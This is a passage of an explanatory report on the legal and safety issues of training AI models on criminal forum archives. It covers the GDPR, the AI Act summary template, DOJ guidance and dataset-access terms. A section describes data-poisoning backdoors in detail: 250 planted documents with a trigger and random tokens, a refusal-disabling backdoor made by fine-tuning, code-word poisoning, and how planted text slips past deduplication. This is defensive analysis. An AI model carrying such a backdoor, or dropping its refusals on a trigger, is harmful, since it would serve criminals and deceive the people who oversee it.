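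Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the organisation's reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that EU member states agreed in October 2026 to write this basis for AI training into the GDPR. The agreement is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament is not expected to settle its own until February 2027. Even if the change becomes law, a developer training on forum text might satisfy Article 6, which lists legitimate interest as a lawful basis, and still fail the additional condition in Article 10.

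According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also want to allow some use of sensitive data, such as health records, in AI training. A 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting this exception to "incidental and residual" processing. That might cover a web crawl that happens to pick up stolen medical records, but a developer who obtained a forum archive knowing it contained such records would have a harder time calling them incidental.

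### The AI Act's training summary

The AI Act's public summary requires disclosure but does not forbid forum text. How much a developer must disclose depends on where the text came from. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a large developer that crawls websites itself to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Most domains are small, so a big forum would probably make the list. Bertuzzi (2025) points out in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the template is unclear about how to measure size and whether to rank text and images separately.

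If the developer gets the same posts in a private dataset from a third party, it has to name the dataset only if the dataset is already publicly known. Otherwise, it can give a general description, for instance that the dataset contains personal data in English and Russian. So two developers could train on the same forum, and only one would have to name it.

The European Commission links the summary's section on removing illegal content to the risk that a model will reproduce such content and spread it widely. It calls removal advisable where illegal content is likely, and its main examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. It does not mention stolen passwords or malware tutorials. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an inadequate summary. However, it will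 not check whether a model was trained on a particular text.

### American guidance on criminal forums

The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data* (2020) is non-binding advice for private security staff who monitor forums about computer crime. It concludes that someone who only reads and collects openly posted messages runs "practically no risk of federal criminal liability". That changes if the person gets in with stolen credentials or by exploiting a flaw in the site. Even breaking the forum's own access rules may raise legal questions. Some forums require applicants to supply malware or stolen data as proof of criminal intent, and supplying either may be a crime.

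This is fairly reassuring for a developer that crawls an open forum, but the department assumes that people collect the information solely for legitimate cybersecurity purposes. Training a guard model to catch criminals probably comes close to that, but training a general-purpose chatbot is further away, and the department does not discuss it. The guidance also excludes drug forums, civil claims, state law and foreign law.

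The department's advice on stolen data is harder to reconcile with training. If a company buys back its own stolen records and finds other victims' records among them, the department advises it to set those aside at once, stop using them, and contact the police or the owners. A developer that buys an archive from an anonymous seller also risks civil penalties, because the seller may be under American sanctions and the buyer can be liable even if it did not know.

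### Terms for sharing archives

A developer could instead ask researchers for an archive. The largest of its kind is CrimeBB, the Cambridge archive used in many of the forum studies. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that it grew from about 48 million posts on four forums in 2018 to more than 129 million on 40 forums in 2025, in six languages and dating back to 2002. The centre's crawler can handle login pages and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated visitors, so the archive probably includes text that OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers would not reach.

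The centre provides data from the archive to academic researchers under legal agreements designed to prevent misuse, rather than sharing it openly. These agreements have covered 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries, according to Pankow and colleagues. The centre has said that recipients must use the data to tackle cybercrime, though it may allow exceptions for data it collected itself.

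De Kock and colleagues similarly restrict access to their dataset of extremist posts. An ethics board approved the project as low-risk because the posts were public and their writers anonymous. The team still releases the data only to verified researchers who agree in writing to use it responsibly, because they worried that people might use it to generate abuse, or to profile or prosecute people unfairly. They also had plans to protect the mental health of the experts who labelled the posts, and a developer labelling criminal posts would need similar plans.

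The same restrictions apply to the models that de Kock and colleagues trained on the posts, although these are only small encoders. It would be odd to restrict them but release a chatbot trained on the same text. Training a public model on a restricted archive seems to defeat the purpose of such terms, since the model may reproduce parts of the archive for people who never agreed to them. An open-weight model is the worst case because anyone can download it and search it for memorised text at leisure.

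A guard that stays on the developer's own computers fits the terms much better, especially if it is meant to stop crime. A company would probably still need a new agreement, because the centre's arrangements are for academics. De Kock and colleagues suggest using separate models for generating text and for monitoring extremism. A developer that crawled the forums itself would not be bound by the agreement, but the reasons for the restrictions would still apply.

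### Posts written to corrupt a model

Anyone who can post on a forum can add text to a future archive of it, so they could use it for data poisoning, which means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. One form is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. For example, a malware seller might want a chatbot to refuse requests for malware unless the prompt contains a trigger known only to the seller's customers.

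In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text a simple backdoor requires. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

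The researchers measured the result with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share.

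This makes the attack look much more practical. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be 10 billion tokens in a collection of 10 trillion. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens. One determined forum member could post that much text, especially with a model to write it.

Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but a backdoor that switches off refusals would be much more serious. Souly and colleagues created one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples in which harmful questions received harmful answers if the trigger was present and refusals if it was not. The number of planted examples again largely determined success, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A forum member could not carry out this attack just by getting posts into a pretraining archive.

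The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The models were small by current standards. The result shows that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour during pretraining, but not that that many forum posts could disable a finished chatbot's refusals.

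Forum members could try a simpler attack than a backdoor by inventing a code word and filling several hundred posts with false explanations that make it sound harmless. A model trained on the archive could then be worse at understanding the word than a model that had to infer its meaning from the request alone. Nobody has tested how many posts this would take.

Leaving out the forums would not remove the risk of poisoning, because attackers can plant text elsewhere on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. But many members of criminal forums have a motive to poison models, and training on a forum archive more than once could help them. If a developer trained on it five times, 50 planted posts would produce 250 exposures. Souly and colleagues did not test whether repeated copies of a document work as well as distinct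 documents.

A guard model trained on forum posts could also be poisoned, but its developer has more control because an attacker who writes a post does not choose its label.

### Scrubbing, deduplication and older archives

Developers can scrub personal details from the text before training, as DarkBERT's developers did. Software finds email addresses and card numbers fairly easily because they have a standard format. Passwords are harder to find, as are posts that identify someone without naming them, such as one about the woman who runs the only bakery in a named village. In a large archive, even good software misses a lot. If it found 99% of 10 million personal details, 100,000 would remain.

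Scrubbing can also remove slang the developer wanted. Some coded terms are names of people or places, and a program that replaced every name with a placeholder would delete many of them.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, reduces memorisation because the model is trained on each stolen detail fewer times. It has to match short passages as well as whole posts, since members may paste the same leaked list into otherwise different messages. It would do less against poisoning, because planted documents can have very little text in common. Those in the gibberish experiment had different openings and random tokens, and shared only the trigger. A search for strange phrases that recur across many posts might find a trigger, but it would also pick up the forum's slang.

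An archive copied before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is less likely to contain posts aimed at chatbots. The copy itself must be that old because some forums let members edit their earlier posts. By December 2026, though, such an archive would lack about 1,200 newer terms from HackForums alone, if terms kept appearing at the rate Yuan and colleagues measured. Many of the stolen passwords in it would no longer work, but most victims would still have the same names and dates of birth. The developer would still need a legal basis for using their data.
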